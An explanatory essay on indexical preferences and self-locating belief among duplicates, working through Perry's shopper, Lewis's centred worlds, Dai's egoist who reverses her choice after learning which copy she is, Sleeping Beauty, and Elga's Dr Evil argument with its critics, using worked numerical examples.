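# Indexical utility among copies: how learning which copy one is can change the best strategy

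## What is an indexical preference, and what does copying do to it?

An indexical preference is a preference whose object depends on who holds it. If Ann and Ben each want some money "to go to me", Ann wants it to go to Ann and Ben wants it to go to Ben. The term comes from the study of language, where words like "I", "here" and "now" are called indexicals because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Much of what people want has this form, such as to be healthy, to be paid or to get home before dark. This causes no puzzle in ordinary life, because there is only one of each person and each knows who they are.

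Copying can create two people who state the same preference but want opposite outcomes. Suppose a machine duplicates a woman in her sleep, and the two women wake up in identical rooms, numbered 1 and 2 on the outside of the doors. They remember the same childhood, reason in the same way and would answer any questionnaire identically. If an experimenter turned up with £10 and asked where it should go, both would answer "to me". But there is only one £10, so the outcome that satisfies the woman in Room 1 disappoints the woman in Room 2.

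Such pairs interest philosophers and decision theorists because learning which copy one is can change which plan is best. Before the duplication, one woman could work out the best plan for dealing with the experimenter. Afterwards there are two women, and each may learn which of the two she is. One of them may then find that the plan works against her, even though she still values the same things and nobody has misled her. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether she would be right to drop the plan, and about whether a theory of rational choice has room for wishes like hers at all. Following the dispute requires a fairly exact idea of what an indexical wish is.

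### Wishes and beliefs with "I" in them

Even people who aren't copies of each other can state a preference in the same words and want different things. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, describes two nationalists who both live by the motto "my country right or wrong". If they come from different countries, they may end up shooting at each other. Their apparent agreement disappears when "my country" is replaced with the name of each country. Armstrong concludes that copies can likewise be identical when their preferences are written with pronouns, but differ once each pronoun is replaced with what it refers to. Two selfish copies who both think "everything to me!" disagree about which states of the world are better, because each wants the gain for herself.

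The best-known argument that a name or description can't always replace the pronoun is about belief, and comes from John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry recalls following a trail of sugar up one supermarket aisle and down the next, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail kept getting thicker until Perry realised that he himself was the shopper, and he stopped to fix the sack in his cart.

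The belief he formed at that moment is hard to state without the word "I". He had believed "the shopper with the torn sack is making a mess" all along, so that can't be what changed. A man who had forgotten his own name could believe "John Perry is making a mess" and go on walking. That belief explains why Perry stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses the pronoun again. Perry also considers a version with mirrors at the ends of the aisle, in which he sees his own reflection, mistakes it for someone else, points and thinks "he is making a mess". That belief is true and about the right man, but it would make him push his cart faster instead of stopping.

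Perry's solution is to separate the state a believer is in from what he believes by being in it. All well-meaning shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, and each will look into their own cart, but each has a belief about a different person. The same is true of the wishes of the two women in the numbered rooms. The women are in the same state of mind, but each has a wish about a different person.

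A second case shows that the difference can matter even when nobody is confused about who they are. Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, counts an attitude as indexical, roughly, if one could express or report it with a sentence containing a word like "I", "here" or "now" ("de se", Latin for "about oneself", covers the cases with "I"). He adapts an example of Perry's in which a bear chases Al while Betty looks on. Both want the bear to leave, and both believe that it will leave if Al rolls up in a ball. Al sensibly rolls up, and Betty sensibly doesn't. They share a goal and agree on every relevant fact, but their beliefs lead them to act differently because only Al can put his belief as "if *I* roll up in a ball, the bear will leave". Their goal is not indexical. An agent can have indexical beliefs without indexical desires, and vice versa.

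David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, takes this point to its extreme, first for knowledge and then for desire. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Since they already know every fact about the world, they must lack a different kind of knowledge, that of where in the world they are. *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats this as the model of an "argument from ignorance", which stipulates that someone has all ordinary knowledge and observes that there is still something they don't know.

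Lewis then supposes that the gods look over their world and find it very good. They want exactly this world and no other, so they have a definite wish about every fact, but neither cares which god he is. If one of them started to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more than before without wanting any further fact to be true. This new desire is indexical. Some philosophers doubt that "I" is special here, though Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he meant.

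### A world with one individual marked

Lewis discusses a problem that W. V. Quine found with the natural idea that a wish is a ranking of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. A cat running from a dog wants to be on a roof. Some possible world contains two cats just like him, one safe on a roof and the other in the dog's jaws. Whether he wants or fears that world depends on which cat he would be.

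It is neither until one says which cat he is. Quine suggested marking a point in the world, at the centre of the cat's pineal gland, and letting the wish apply to worlds with such a mark. Lewis offers a tidier version, a pair made up of a world and one of its inhabitants, usually called a centred world. He says that very little changes in decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, if its probabilities and utilities (numbers for how good an outcome is) attach to such pairs instead of to whole worlds. The agent still weighs the value of each possibility by its probability and adds up the results, but there are more possibilities to weigh, since one world now supplies several.

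Indexical utility, *u(w, i)*, is the value of world *w* from the standpoint of individual *i* in it. World utility, *U(w)*, depends on the world alone. It is the special case of indexical utility in which *u(w, i)* is the same for every *i* in *w*.

In the £10 example, let A be the world in which the woman in Room 1 gets the money and B the world in which the woman in Room 2 does. For a selfish agent, *u(w, i)* is the money that *i* receives in *w*, so *u*(A, 1) = 10 and *u*(A, 2) = 0, while *u*(B, 1) = 0 and *u*(B, 2) = 10. Both women have the same function *u*, which is the exact sense in which they share every preference word for word. They differ only in the value of *i*, so the woman in Room 1 ranks A above B and the woman in Room 2 ranks B above A.

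Indexical preferences don't always put copies in conflict. Suppose one of Lewis's gods gets a fixed bonus of satisfaction from being on the tallest mountain, the same in every world. Then *u(w, i)* = *U(w)* + *c(i)*, where *c(i)* depends only on who he is. His utility is indexical, but he ranks worlds just as the other god does, so they never disagree about what to bring about. Copies conflict only if moving the mark from one individual to another changes the order of the worlds. Even selfish copies therefore agree on some choices, such as preferring £5 each to £4 each.

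### What copies might care about

Copies need not be selfish towards each other. Armstrong separates four idealised kinds of agent: one who serves an impersonal cause, one who cares about everybody's total welfare, one who cares about everybody's average welfare, and one who cares only about herself. For copies, it helps to add a fifth, who is devoted to one particular individual, whether or not she is that individual. The table adds a third outcome, C, in which each woman gets £4, and gives the value of each outcome for each kind of agent. It assumes that money is equally useful to everyone and that each further pound is worth as much as the last.

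| What the agent cares about | A: £10 to Room 1 | B: £10 to Room 2 | C: £4 to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herself only, and she is in Room 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Herself only, and she is in Room 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| All copies, by total | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| All copies, by average | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| An impersonal cause | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| The woman in Room 1, whoever the agent is | 10 | 0 | 4 |

A world utility can be recognised by its having a single row that is the same for both women, as it is for every kind of agent here except the selfish one, which needs a row for each woman.

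Armstrong describes an agent who treats her own life and pleasure as secondary to a cause, such as shareholder value or the coming of the Messiah. Her numbers match those of the agent who adds up welfare, because whatever either copy receives goes to the cause. Unlike that agent, she would let both copies go hungry if it helped the cause. An agent can also care about all her copies without caring about anyone else. Armstrong allows for a woman who would keep a chocolate bar from a stranger but not mind whether she or her duplicate eats it.

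Totals and averages rank A, B and C in the same order because each outcome contains two people, but the two rankings can differ when the number of people varies. Suppose that in a fourth outcome, D, the machine breaks down, no duplicate appears, and the one woman gets £7. D ranks last by total (7, against 8 and 10 for the others) but first by average (7, against 4 and 5). D raises a different problem for a selfish copy, because one of the two women does not exist in it. Whether she cares about the woman who does exist depends on whether her selfishness is physical (attached to this particular individual) or psychological (attached to whoever carries on her mind in that world).

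The last row is the easiest to confuse with selfishness. Its numbers are the same as those in the first row, so in Room 1 nobody could tell a selfish woman from one who is devoted to the occupant of Room 1. The difference shows in Room 2, where a selfish woman wants B and a woman with this devotion wants A, even though A gives her nothing.

Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* says that one way to design a selfish agent is to write a sufficiently detailed description of the agent into its utility function when it is made, and never change it. He adds that humans can't work like this from the start, since nobody is born with a description of themselves in their brain. A commenter on the essay suggests that people use something more like a pointer, and compares it to a file position stored on a computer, which leads to different data when moved to a machine with different files. The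 comparison suits indexical preferences well. Copying also causes a problem for the description, because anything that fits the woman's memories and character fits both copies. To single out one of them, the description has to mention something they don't share, such as which room each is in.

Unequal concern can also be mistaken for an indexical preference. Suppose both women think the occupant of Room 1 matters more, and value each outcome at 0.7 times what she gets plus 0.3 times what the occupant of Room 2 gets. A is then worth 7, B is worth 3 and C is worth 4. This preference may be unfair, but it isn't indexical, because the woman in Room 2 calculates the same values and also ranks A first. Devotion to one named individual is the extreme case, with weights of 1 and 0.

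Now suppose each woman gives a weight of 0.7 to *herself* and 0.3 to the other. The values are again 7, 3 and 4 for the woman in Room 1, but they are 3, 7 and 4 for the woman in Room 2. The woman in Room 2 puts B first and A last, so the two disagree even though each cares a fair amount about the other. A preference is indexical if its weights move when the mark moves, regardless of how unequal the weights are or how selfish the agent is in the everyday sense.

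### Deciding when someone else is deciding the same thing

A policy, or strategy, is a rule that fixes what to do for each thing one might learn. "Open the box if my door has a 1 on it, and leave it shut if it has a 2" is a policy, and both copies can have the same one. An ex ante judgment is made before learning a given fact, and an ex post judgment is made afterwards. For a selfish copy who thinks she is equally likely to be in either room, outcome A is worth 5 ex ante, the average of 10 and 0. Ex post, once she has seen the number on her door, it is worth either 10 or 0.

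Lewis works through a case in which someone has to act without knowing who he is. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac whom Lewis borrows from Perry, is lost in a library. He has read enough to know that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one in the Stanford library, who must go downstairs to get out, and one in the Widener library at Harvard, who must go up. Each man can go up or down, so there are four kinds of world, and Lingens could be either man in each, which makes eight cases. In the world where both go down, the Stanford man escapes and the Widener man does not. Whether that outcome is good for Lingens depends on which man he is, so *u(w, i)* takes two values in a single world.

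Lewis lets the two amnesiacs choose independently. If they were copies with the same evidence, two of the four sorts of world would drop out, because any reasoning that led one of them to go downstairs would lead the other to do the same. Armstrong calls any restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach a linking. For copies, the important linking is that identical reasoning from identical information leads to identical choices. Tossing a mental coin doesn't remove this link, since both copies would settle on the same odds. Armstrong also points out that believing in such a link can make it true. Two identical agents will decide alike if they both assume they will. If they both assume they will decide differently, they will still decide alike, because they reason identically from that assumption too.

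Decision theorists disagree about whether a copy may take the link into account. A causal decision theorist rates an action by what it causes. An evidential decision theorist rates it by what she should expect to be the case, given that she performs it. Suppose both women are selfish, and each room has a button that costs the woman who presses it £1 and gives the other woman £3. A causal decision theorist doesn't press, because she reasons that her press can't affect what happens next door and would leave her £1 worse off whatever the other woman does. Her copy doesn't press either, so both end up with nothing. An evidential decision theorist presses, because she reasons that if she does, her copy has almost certainly pressed too, which leaves her £2 up, and that if she doesn't, she can expect nothing.

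The two theories disagree only because the women are selfish. If the women cared about their combined total, each press would add £2 to it through its direct effects alone, and followers of both theories would press.

### Sleeping Beauty

A copy who doesn't know which copy she is has what philosophers call self-locating uncertainty, and it is natural to assign probabilities to the possibilities. Philosophers have long argued about how to do this, mostly by discussing the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. On Sunday, experimenters toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her on Monday without telling her the day, then put her back to sleep that evening. If the coin landed heads, they let her sleep through Tuesday. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday, again without telling her the day. When she wakes, how confident should she be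 that the coin landed heads?

In a variant by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two people in separate identical rooms if it lands tails, so there is no original Beauty. Armstrong treats the two versions as the same problem, except for how much the people, or the successive awakenings, care about each other. The awakenings in the drug version may not care about each other, even though they are all one woman. Her Tuesday self will not remember Monday, and Armstrong doubts it is obvious that her Monday self would give up a chocolate so that her Tuesday self could have three.

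Two rules compete. Under the self-sampling assumption, Beauty leaves the probabilities of the possible worlds as they were on Sunday, and then reasons as if she were a random pick from the observers who exist in whichever world is real. (Strictly, from those in her "reference class", which here means all the awakened Beauties.) Under the self-indication assumption, she reasons as if she were a random pick from all the observers who might exist, given what she knows. The two rules yield these probabilities:

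| Where Beauty might be | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

People who accept the self-sampling answer are called halfers, and they give even odds on heads and tails. People who accept the self-indication answer are called thirders, and they give odds of two to one for tails. Long-run frequencies don't resolve the disagreement, because the two sides disagree about whether to count runs of the experiment or awakenings. In a thousand runs, about 500 come up heads, which favours the halfers. Those runs contain about 1,500 awakenings, and only about 500 of them follow heads, which favours the thirders.

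Each answer has an awkward consequence. The thirder gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, wakes up exactly as she knew she would, and now gives it 1/3. If the halfer is told that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday and divides 1/2 by the remaining 3/4, which makes heads 2/3 likely, a strange result for a fair coin. The thirder, told the same, arrives at 1/2. Peter J. Lewis, in *Credence and self-location*, tries to keep part of both answers by proposing that Beauty give 1/2 to the coin's having fallen heads, but 1/3 to its having fallen heads *and* today's being Monday. This is hard to accept because if the coin fell heads, Monday is the only day on which she is awake, so one would expect the two probabilities to be equal.

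These probabilities alone don't determine how Beauty should bet. Armstrong observes that a halfer who follows evidential decision theory generally makes the same choices as a thirder who follows causal decision theory. Suppose each may bet on the coin at every awakening and cares about the total winnings across all awakenings. The thirder counts only the current bet but thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. The halfer thinks the two are equally likely but counts two bets after tails, so both give tails double weight. We therefore couldn't tell from Beauty's bets which probability she held. To predict her bets, we would also need to know her decision theory and what she wants for this awakening and the others.

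## How can learning which copy one is reverse a choice?

In the discussion that followed *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai gave a short example of such a reversal. A machine is about to copy an egoist. Afterwards, an experimenter will offer one of the copies a choice between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants whichever copy gets the offer to choose the 2 units for the other copy, but the copy who gets it wants the 1 unit for herself. Dai concluded that the egoist would want to turn herself into some other kind of agent before the machine started.

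### One unit for me or two for her

Before the copying, how the egoist ranks the two options, Keep and Give, depends on how she thinks of the two women who will wake up. If she regards both equally as her future self, she ranks Give first. She might say that she has an even chance of becoming either woman, which makes Keep worth half a unit to her and Give worth 1. Or she might say that she will become both and add up what they get, which makes Keep worth 1 unit and Give worth 2. She would prefer Keep from the start if she thought of only one woman as her future self and expected that woman to get the offer.

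After the copying, both women are awake and neither has heard from the experimenter. Each thinks she has a ½ chance of being the chooser. For a selfish agent, *u(w, i)* is the number of units that *i* receives in *w*, so Keep is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ and Give is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. If the experimenter asked each woman to write down an instruction for the chooser, both would write "Give".

Then the experimenter knocks on one of the doors. The woman behind it now knows that she is the chooser, and Keep is worth 1 to her and Give is worth nothing. The woman next door hears no knock and works out that she is not the chooser.

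| Who is judging, and when | Keep | Give | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The egoist, before the copying | ½ | 1 | Give |
| Either copy, before the knock | ½ | 1 | Give |
| The chooser, after the knock | 1 | 0 | Keep |
| The other copy, after the knock | 0 | 2 | Give |

The chooser still has the same function *u*, and she hasn't learned anything surprising about the world, because she knew all along that one copy would get the offer and the other wouldn't. She has learned only the value of *i*, so she now values each outcome from the standpoint of one of the women instead of averaging over both, as she did before the knock.

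This change is a large loss by her own earlier standards. If both women foresee that the chooser will keep the unit, each expects half a unit instead of 1. Before the knock, each would therefore sacrifice up to half a unit to bind the chooser to Give.

Linked decisions play no part here, since only one woman acts. An evidential decision theorist in the chooser's position would keep the unit just as a causal decision theorist would, because her keeping it is no sign that anyone else has done anything. (If both women got the offer at once, they would face a symmetric dilemma like the one with the £1 and £3 buttons.)

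### How much a copy has to care

Few people are complete egoists, and enough concern for the other copy would prevent the reversal. To find how much is enough, suppose the choice is between *a* units for the chooser and *b* units for the other copy, and each copy values a unit for the other *k* times as much as a unit for herself. An egoist has *k* = 0, and someone who cares about both copies equally has *k* = 1.

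Once she knows her role, the chooser compares *a* with *kb*, and keeps if *a* is larger. Before she knows it, she has to allow for both roles:

- Keep is worth ½*a* + ½*ka*, which is ½(1 + *k*)*a*.
- Give is worth ½*kb* + ½*b*, which is ½(1 + *k*)*b*.

The factor ½(1 + *k*) appears in both lines, so it makes no difference to the ranking. A copy who doesn't know her role prefers Give whenever *b* is greater than *a*, however little she cares about the other copy. Each unit is as likely to go to her as to the other woman, so her partiality towards herself has nothing to work on. (Some philosophers have hoped to derive impartial concern from lotteries over identities like this one.)

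She therefore switches from Give to Keep exactly when *kb* < *a* < *b*. In Dai's case, with 1 unit against 2, she switches if *k* is less than ½. A copy who gives a weight of 0.7 to herself and 0.3 to the other has a *k* of 3/7, or about 0.43, so she still switches. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, *k* is about 0.67 and she sticks to Give. For any *k* above zero, the offers that make her switch are those with *b* between *a* and *a*/*k*. A copy with *k* = 0.1 would switch to Keep if giving up 1 unit brought the other copy 9 units, but not if it brought her 11.

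If *k* = 1, the condition can't hold, because *b* would have to be both smaller and larger than *a*. But the reversal doesn't require selfishness. Suppose each copy cares three times as much about the other as about herself, and the choice is between 2 units for the chooser and 1 for the other copy. Before the knock, both want Keep, since 2 is more than 1. After it, the chooser values the other's 1 unit at 3, so she prefers to give up her own 2. The ranking reverses in the opposite direction, again because she weights herself and her copy unequally.

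The reversal also depends on the even odds. If an egoist thinks she has a probability *p* of being the chooser, she prefers Give only if (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pa*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, *p* must be below ⅔. A copy who was already 70% sure of being the chooser would prefer Keep before the knock, so the knock would not change her preference.

### Why ordinary learning causes no such conflict

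People learn things all the time without turning against their own plans. A woman who plans to take an umbrella if it is raining and leave it at home if it is dry doesn't object to the plan when she sees rain. Suppose the world may be in any of several states, and write *P(s)* for the probability of state *s*. A plan *f* picks an act *f(s)* for each state, and *v(f(s), s)* is the payoff of that act in that state. The value of the whole plan in advance is

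*V(f)* = the sum, over all states *s*, of *P(s)* × *v(f(s), s)*.

The act *f(s)* appears only in this sum's term for state *s*, so the best plan consists of the best act for each state, chosen separately. When she learns that the state is *s*, she compares the acts by their payoffs in *s*, as she did when she made the plan, so the planned act is still best or tied for best. The same proof covers partial information if we replace single states with groups of states she can't tell apart, and certain payoffs with expected ones. The only exceptions are states to which she gave zero probability, because the acts planned for them don't affect the plan's value.

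Economists call this agreement between earlier and later rankings dynamic consistency. Siniscalchi (2010) explains in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* that it holds for people who maximise expected utility, update their probabilities by Bayes' rule and don't change their attitude to risk. He ties it closely to a postulate of the statistician Leonard Savage, often called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two plans have the same result in some state, what that result is shouldn't affect the choice between them.

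Ordinary learning can reverse the choices of people who break the principle. Siniscalchi uses an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the other 60 are blue and green in unknown proportions. In one version, someone wins a prize if the ball drawn is green. If it isn't green, she is told so and then bets on amber or blue for the same prize. Suppose she judges each plan by the mixture of balls that is worst for it. A plan to bet on blue wins with any blue or green ball, so it has 60 winning balls whatever the mixture. A plan to bet on amber may have only 30, because there may be no green balls. She therefore plans to bet on blue. But once she learns that the ball isn't green, the worst case for blue is that there are no blue balls, so she switches to amber.

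Her plans for blue and amber paid the same if the ball was green, yet that payoff affected how she ranked them, which Savage's principle forbids. Dai's egoist does not rank plans this way. She maximises expected utility at every stage and her probabilities are orthodox, so the fault must lie elsewhere in the proof.

To find it, replace the states with the two women. Let woman 1 be the chooser and woman 2 the other copy, and let *f*(1) and *f*(2) be the acts planned for them. What each woman receives may depend on both acts, so a copy who doesn't know which woman she is values the plan at

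*V(f)* = ½ × *v*₁(*f*(1), *f*(2)) + ½ × *v*₂(*f*(1), *f*(2)).

Now *f*(1) appears in both terms. Changing what woman 1 does changes what woman 2 gets, so we can no longer pick the best act for each woman separately. When a copy learns that she is woman 1, she keeps the first term and drops the second. In Dai's example, where woman 2 has nothing to decide, all the value of Give came from the second term.

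A person who has learned something is ordinarily right to drop the terms for the possibilities it rules out. If it is raining, nobody is living through a sunny version of today. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, discusses this habit as consequentialism, which in economics means that later preferences ignore forgone payoffs and events that didn't happen. The chooser likewise drops the possibility of being woman 2. But unlike the sunny day, woman 2 is real, and she will get 2 units or nothing in the next room depending on what the chooser does.

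### When the copies agree again

The proof shows that one way to restore agreement is to remove the cross-effects. If each copy's act affects only what she herself receives, then *f*(1) appears only in the first term and *f*(2) only in the second, and the argument for ordinary states applies unchanged. For example, two egoists who each choose only their own breakfast can plan it before either knows which one she is, and neither will regret the plan.

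A cross-effect doesn't always reverse a choice. If the options were 3 units for the chooser or 2 for the other copy, an egoist would prefer Keep at every stage. Her act would still affect the other copy, but not enough to change her ranking from one stage to the next.

The other way is to give the copies a shared world utility *U(w)* and make sure that every copy exists in every world they consider possible. Each woman then values a plan at the expected value of *U*, whichever woman she is. She also learns nothing about which world is real when she learns which woman she is, since both women exist in every possible world. If the pair *f*(1), *f*(2) is the best plan available, woman 1 can't improve matters by changing *f*(1) while woman 2 keeps to *f*(2), because the changed pair would then be a better plan than the best one.

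Team theory studies a more general version of this problem, in which several people share one payoff but have different information. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) restates the result that an optimal strategy for the team must be "person-by-person" optimal, meaning that no member can raise the shared payoff by departing from it alone.

A person-by-person optimal plan isn't always the best plan. Suppose two copies share a goal that gains 10 if both press a red button, 5 if both press a blue one, and nothing if they press different colours. Both pressing blue is person-by-person optimal, because either copy would lose the 5 by switching alone, but both pressing red would gain twice as much. Copies that share a world utility have no reason to leave the best plan while the others follow it, but copies who reason one at a time may not find that plan.

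The requirement that every copy exists in every world is also a restriction. If a coin toss decides how many copies there are, being a particular copy may be evidence about how the coin landed, and it becomes less clear how to count linked decisions.

### Dai's argument about the independence axiom

The proof about ordinary learning adds up payoffs one state at a time. The usual justification is the independence axiom, one of the foundations of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, for any outcomes X, Y and Z, someone prefers X to Y if and only if she prefers a lottery that gives X with probability *p* and otherwise Z to the same lottery with Y in place of X. For example, if she prefers an apple to a pear, she should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or a plum to a coin toss for a pear or a plum.

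In 2009 Dai argued that the axiom makes no sense when *p* measures self-locating uncertainty. The axiom is plausible for ordinary lotteries because only one possible world is actual. Nobody gets both the apple and the plum, so the plum should not affect how good the apple is. But if *p* is the probability of being in one room instead of another, both rooms are real, and what happens in one can matter for the other in two ways. The interaction may be physical, in that an act in one room has effects in the other. Or it may be what Dai calls a preferential interaction, in which how much a copy values something in her own room depends on what her counterpart has.

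He illustrates the preferential kind with a game. A machine copies you in your sleep, and the original and the clone wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A injects whoever presses it with vaccine A, and button B does the same with vaccine B. Button C injects the original with A and the clone with B. Your goal is for at least one of you to receive an effective vaccine. Your decisions are linked, so you will both press the same button, and the sensible one is C.

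Some numbers, which are not Dai's, make the conflict with the axiom easier to see. Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to be effective. If both copies press A, there is a 50% chance that both are safe and a 50% chance that neither is. The same is true of B, so the copies should be indifferent between A and B. If a copy who doesn't know which one she is presses C, she has an even chance of getting vaccine A or vaccine B. By the axiom, an even mixture of two things she likes equally should be exactly as good as either one alone. But C is far better than A or B, because it is certain to protect one of the copies.

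Dai considers two ways to describe the outcomes. A local outcome, such as "I get vaccine A", has no fixed utility, because its value depends on what the other copy got. An outcome that covers both rooms, such as "both of us get vaccine A", has a utility, but it is the same outcome whichever room you are in, so the probability of being the original plays no part in the decision. Dai concludes that this probability would need some new practical meaning within an extended decision theory. He thinks that until it has one, it isn't completely clear what people are disagreeing about when they argue over Sleeping Beauty.

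A defender of the axiom can reasonably answer that outcomes should cover both rooms. This works well in the vaccine game because the copies share a goal and both exist in every world. For the same reason, the game produces no reversal. If the original learns that she is the original, buttons A and C do the same thing for her, and she is happy with either as long as she expects her clone to get vaccine B.

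Even with a complete description of both rooms, Dai's egoist can't value the outcome "the chooser gets nothing and the other copy gets 2" until we say which woman she is. Lewis's pairs of a world and an inhabitant add that information. They also preserve the axiom in a sense, since each pair includes the whole world and leaves nothing outside it to interact with. But a single act now changes the payoff in several pairs at once, so we can't find the best plan one pair at a time. The axiom can therefore still hold formally, but it loses the guarantee that made it useful for planning, that the best plan stays best after learning.

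A similar dispute exists in the philosophy of physics. On Hugh Everett's "many worlds" view of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality, and each branch contains a successor of the person who made the measurement. The physicist David Deutsch argued that this person can treat the branches much as Savage's theory treats uncertain states. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects to this analogy with ordinary decisions under uncertainty. The branches have almost no physical influence on each other once they separate, but somebody might still care how the results are distributed among them, just as the players of the vaccine game care that they don't both get the same injection.

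### Dr Evil loses track of who he is

A person can also change his mind when he stops knowing which copy he is. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines Dr Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, who never mislead anyone, saying that they have made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr Evil's at every moment, including reading this message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise they will torture him.

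Dr Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates of himself, so whether he should surrender depends on how sure he can be that he isn't a duplicate. The following payoffs are illustrative.

| | If he is Dr Evil | If he is Dup |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the attack | 10 | −100 |
| Surrender | 0 | 0 |

Before the message he is certain that he is Dr Evil, and carrying on is worth 10. If the message leaves him with even odds of being Dr Evil, carrying on is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 100 = −45, so he should surrender. In general, if he is Dr Evil with probability *q*, carrying on is worth 110*q* − 100. This is positive only when *q* is above 10/11, or about 91%, so a doubt of about 10% is enough to make surrender the better choice.

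Unlike in Dai's case, Dr Evil's act doesn't affect what happens to Dup, or vice versa. The best plan for both is "carry on if I am Dr Evil, surrender if I am Dup", and the only obstacle is that neither man knows which half applies to him. An uncertain Dr Evil would therefore want to find out. If he expects to learn who he is before he acts, his prospects are worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, compared with 0 for surrendering without knowing. For the two women waiting for the knock, the same kind of news lowers the value of their prospects from 1 to ½.

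There is still a conflict between the earlier Dr Evil and the later one, because before reading the message he would like his later self to ignore it. The proof about ordinary learning doesn't rule out this conflict, because it assumes that new information only eliminates possibilities the person had already allowed for. The message adds a possibility that Dr Evil had never seriously considered, which is that he might be a duplicate in somebody's laboratory.

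### Should he give it even odds?

Elga argues that Dr Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr Evil. His principle is that two centred worlds deserve equal probability if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres can't tell their situations apart. The principle applies only within a single possible world, so you needn't take seriously the idea that you are a brain in a vat merely because such a brain is possible, but you should if you know that there really is one with experiences just like yours.

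Dr Evil can't work out which man he is from his memories of growing up as Dr Evil, because he knows that Dup has the same apparent memories. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who spends the night locked in the boot of his car and knows that he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the earlier waking. When O'Leary wakes, the fact that he doesn't remember waking before gives him no reason to think that it is one o'clock.

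That establishes some doubt, but it doesn't show that the odds are even. To argue that they are, Elga describes a man named Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. In one version of the experiment, they let only Al wake if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wake if it lands tails, while the other man stays in a coma. Elga claims that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a probability of 10%.

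Even odds follow from this by algebra. Let *p* be Al's probability for being Al when both men wake up. The coin doesn't affect who he is, so "heads, and I am Al" has probability 0.1*p*, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" has probability 0.9(1 − *p*). When he wakes in the coma version, he learns that one of these is true. The probability of heads is then 0.1*p* divided by the sum of the two probabilities, which equals 10% only if *p* is ½.

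Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, find this argument circular. Suppose Al starts out 90% confident that he is Al. The two possibilities then have probabilities of 0.09 each, so on waking he should raise his probability for heads from 10% to 50%, which is perfectly consistent. Waking leaves the probability of heads at 10% only if he already gave himself even odds of being the duplicate, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Their objection seems right, but it applies only to the proof. They accept even odds as a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either identity, and they agree that Dr Evil should surrender if his fear of torture outweighs the thrill of his plans. On the payoffs above, even a Dr Evil who was 90% sure of himself would surrender, though only by a narrow margin.

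Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, goes further and denies that Dr Evil has good reason to give any exact probability that he is the duplicate. He relies on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that goes back to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette spin is risky because we have good reason to give each slot a particular probability, but whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain because we have no good reason to settle on any one number. Weatherson thinks the question "am I the duplicate?" is also uncertain, and that answering "50%" turns ignorance into a precise guide to action.

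Weatherson represents such a state of mind by a range of probabilities. If Dr Evil's evidence is the same for both identities, he should treat them alike, but he can do that by giving each a range of 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8, or 0 to 1. The coma argument doesn't persuade Weatherson either, because he thinks learning something can make a risky matter uncertain. Suppose Jane knows that Mack picks a horse by rolling a fair die, and she knows nothing about the six horses in the race. Then she hears from the noise next door that Mack has won. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse number two won, and since she has no definite probability for the horse, she no longer has one for the die. On waking, Al is in the same position with his coin.

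How much this matters to Dr Evil depends on how wide the range is. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, carrying on is worth between −56 and −34 on the payoffs above. With 0.2 to 0.8, it is worth between −78 and −12. Surrender is better throughout both ranges. The answer becomes unclear only if the range extends above 0.91. With the full range of 0 to 1, carrying on is worth anything from −100 to 10, so Dr Evil needs a further rule for choosing. If that rule is to avoid the worst result, he surrenders.

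Weatherson also objects to equal probabilities as such. Suppose there are infinitely many duplicates of a woman named Morgan, with serial numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. If she gives every number the same probability, each must get zero, yet she is certain that she has one of them. This violates countable additivity, a standard rule that requires the probabilities of the separate numbers to add up to 1. Some probability theorists reject the rule anyway, so the objection counts against Elga's principle but doesn't refute it, and it matters little when there are only two candidates.

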